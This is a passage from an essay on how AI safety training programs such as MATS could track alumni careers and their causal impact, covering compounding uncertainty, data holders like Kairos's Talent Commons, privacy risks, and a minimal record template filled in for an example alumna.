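| The change made a released model safer | None | Tests of released models before and after the change | The same tests showing no difference |

Uncertainty compounds along the chain. Suppose an evaluator is 60% confident that Apollo needed MATS, 50% confident that the study needed Apollo, and 10% confident that the study changed OpenAI's practice. If each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, the chance that MATS changed OpenAI's practice through this study is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%.

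Apollo's overall influence could be much greater than that, because this is only one of its projects. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's evaluations appear in the system cards of at least four OpenAI models and three Anthropic ones. Those cards are good evidence that labs used Apollo's work, and an evaluator could ask the labs whether any of the results changed a release.

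### Who holds the data

The field has no shared record of careers. The closest thing may be Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants that Kairos is piloting with several organizations in the United States. It is mainly meant to help employers and programs find promising people. Kairos hopes others will later build on it, for example to track the impact of training programs, but that part doesn't exist yet.

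The raw data behind Christopher Clay's 647 profiles contains personal information, so he approves requests for it one at a time and asks people outside the major AI safety organizations to explain how they would use it. This is sensible, but it means most readers can't check his classifications.

Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS probably contain the most evidence. One commenter on the audit wished the funder would release at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Another suggested that publishing might distort its decisions. The funder could reduce that risk by releasing its definitions, sample sizes and outcome counts while keeping its judgments of people private. The investigations may also not show what MATS caused, because a funder mainly asks which available grant is best, as a commenter with experience in global health pointed out.

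Common standards for tracking outcomes are still only an idea. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving's careers team said that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and that it was considering an internal project to set clearer standards. The report covers a call for proposals across many causes, especially global health, rather than Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. One of the call's 28 grants will help ODI, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries, measure its program's long-term effect on careers and institutions. AI safety programs that place people in government could learn from that work.

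### Privacy

A useful record would combine someone's rejected applications, employment history and colleagues' opinions, and a leak could hurt their career. If the same database is used for both hiring and evaluation, people also have a reason to leave out their failures, and mentors have a reason to be kind, because they know employers will read the profiles.

Kairos promises that candidates will always be able to see everything on their profile, add to it, and leave at any time. This protects candidates, but those who leave may be the ones whose careers went badly, so evaluators would need to know at least how many people left from each cohort. Evaluators should also keep their notes separate from anything employers can search.

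Removing names is not enough to hide people's identities in such a small field. Anyone who knows the field would recognize a winter 2022–23 participant who founded a London group that tests models for deception. Averages for a large cohort can be anonymous, but a detailed history of one career usually can't be, so process tracing needs the person's consent.

### Should a small program bother?

One commenter on the audit argued that programs at this stage should stop worrying about whether they work and focus on improving. The commenter recommended choosing a short-term measure of performance, hiring a talented manager and listening to participants, and was sure that the programs work and at least do no harm.

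Some of this is good advice, but a program can improve a short-term measure without helping anyone if it admits people who are about to get jobs anyway. A program can also do harm by discouraging people or leading them into capability work.

Kidd has made a better case, which is that these programs mainly aim to reduce the risk of human extinction. Nobody can observe that risk directly, and near-term measures might be badly misleading. Good evaluators would need to understand AI safety strategy, and few people do. Kidd's worry that results would come too late also applies here.

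These are good reasons not to trace every alumnus's work through to its eventual effects, but they apply less to recording dates and plans, which takes minutes and may be impossible to do later. If a program has 30 alumni and spends 20 minutes on each at three points over four years, the total is 30 hours. It could reserve process tracing for its most important claimed success and two or three alumni chosen at random, so that it doesn't investigate only its favorites. Kidd has suggested a database that charts the careers of everyone in AI safety, which is compatible with this approach.

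### A minimal record for each alumnus

The table shows what a program could keep, filled in for Ines.

| When | What to record | Ines's entry |
|---|---|---|
| On the application form | Current job, other offers, plan if rejected, earlier courses and grants, and permission to follow up | Writes payments software; no offers; has drafted an application to the safety institute; one online course; agrees to follow-up |
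| At the decision | Date, score and cutoff | Two points above the cutoff |
| At the end | Work produced, and who did what | One paper; her mentor chose the question and she ran the experiments |
| After one, two and four years | Employer, team, type of role and start date, with the source and date of the check, or "not found" | Year one: safety institute, testing team, safety role; confirmed by email |
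| When someone claims a change | What changed, a document, who else contributed, and a colleague who could confirm or deny it | Tests now allow more attempts; revision history; two colleagues; her team leader agrees to an interview |

The one-line entry about Ines's draft application shows that she was already trying to reach the institute before the fellowship, which a survey of her current job would not reveal. The program should keep the same application, decision and career entries for rejected applicants who agree to it, so that an evaluator can compare her with them.
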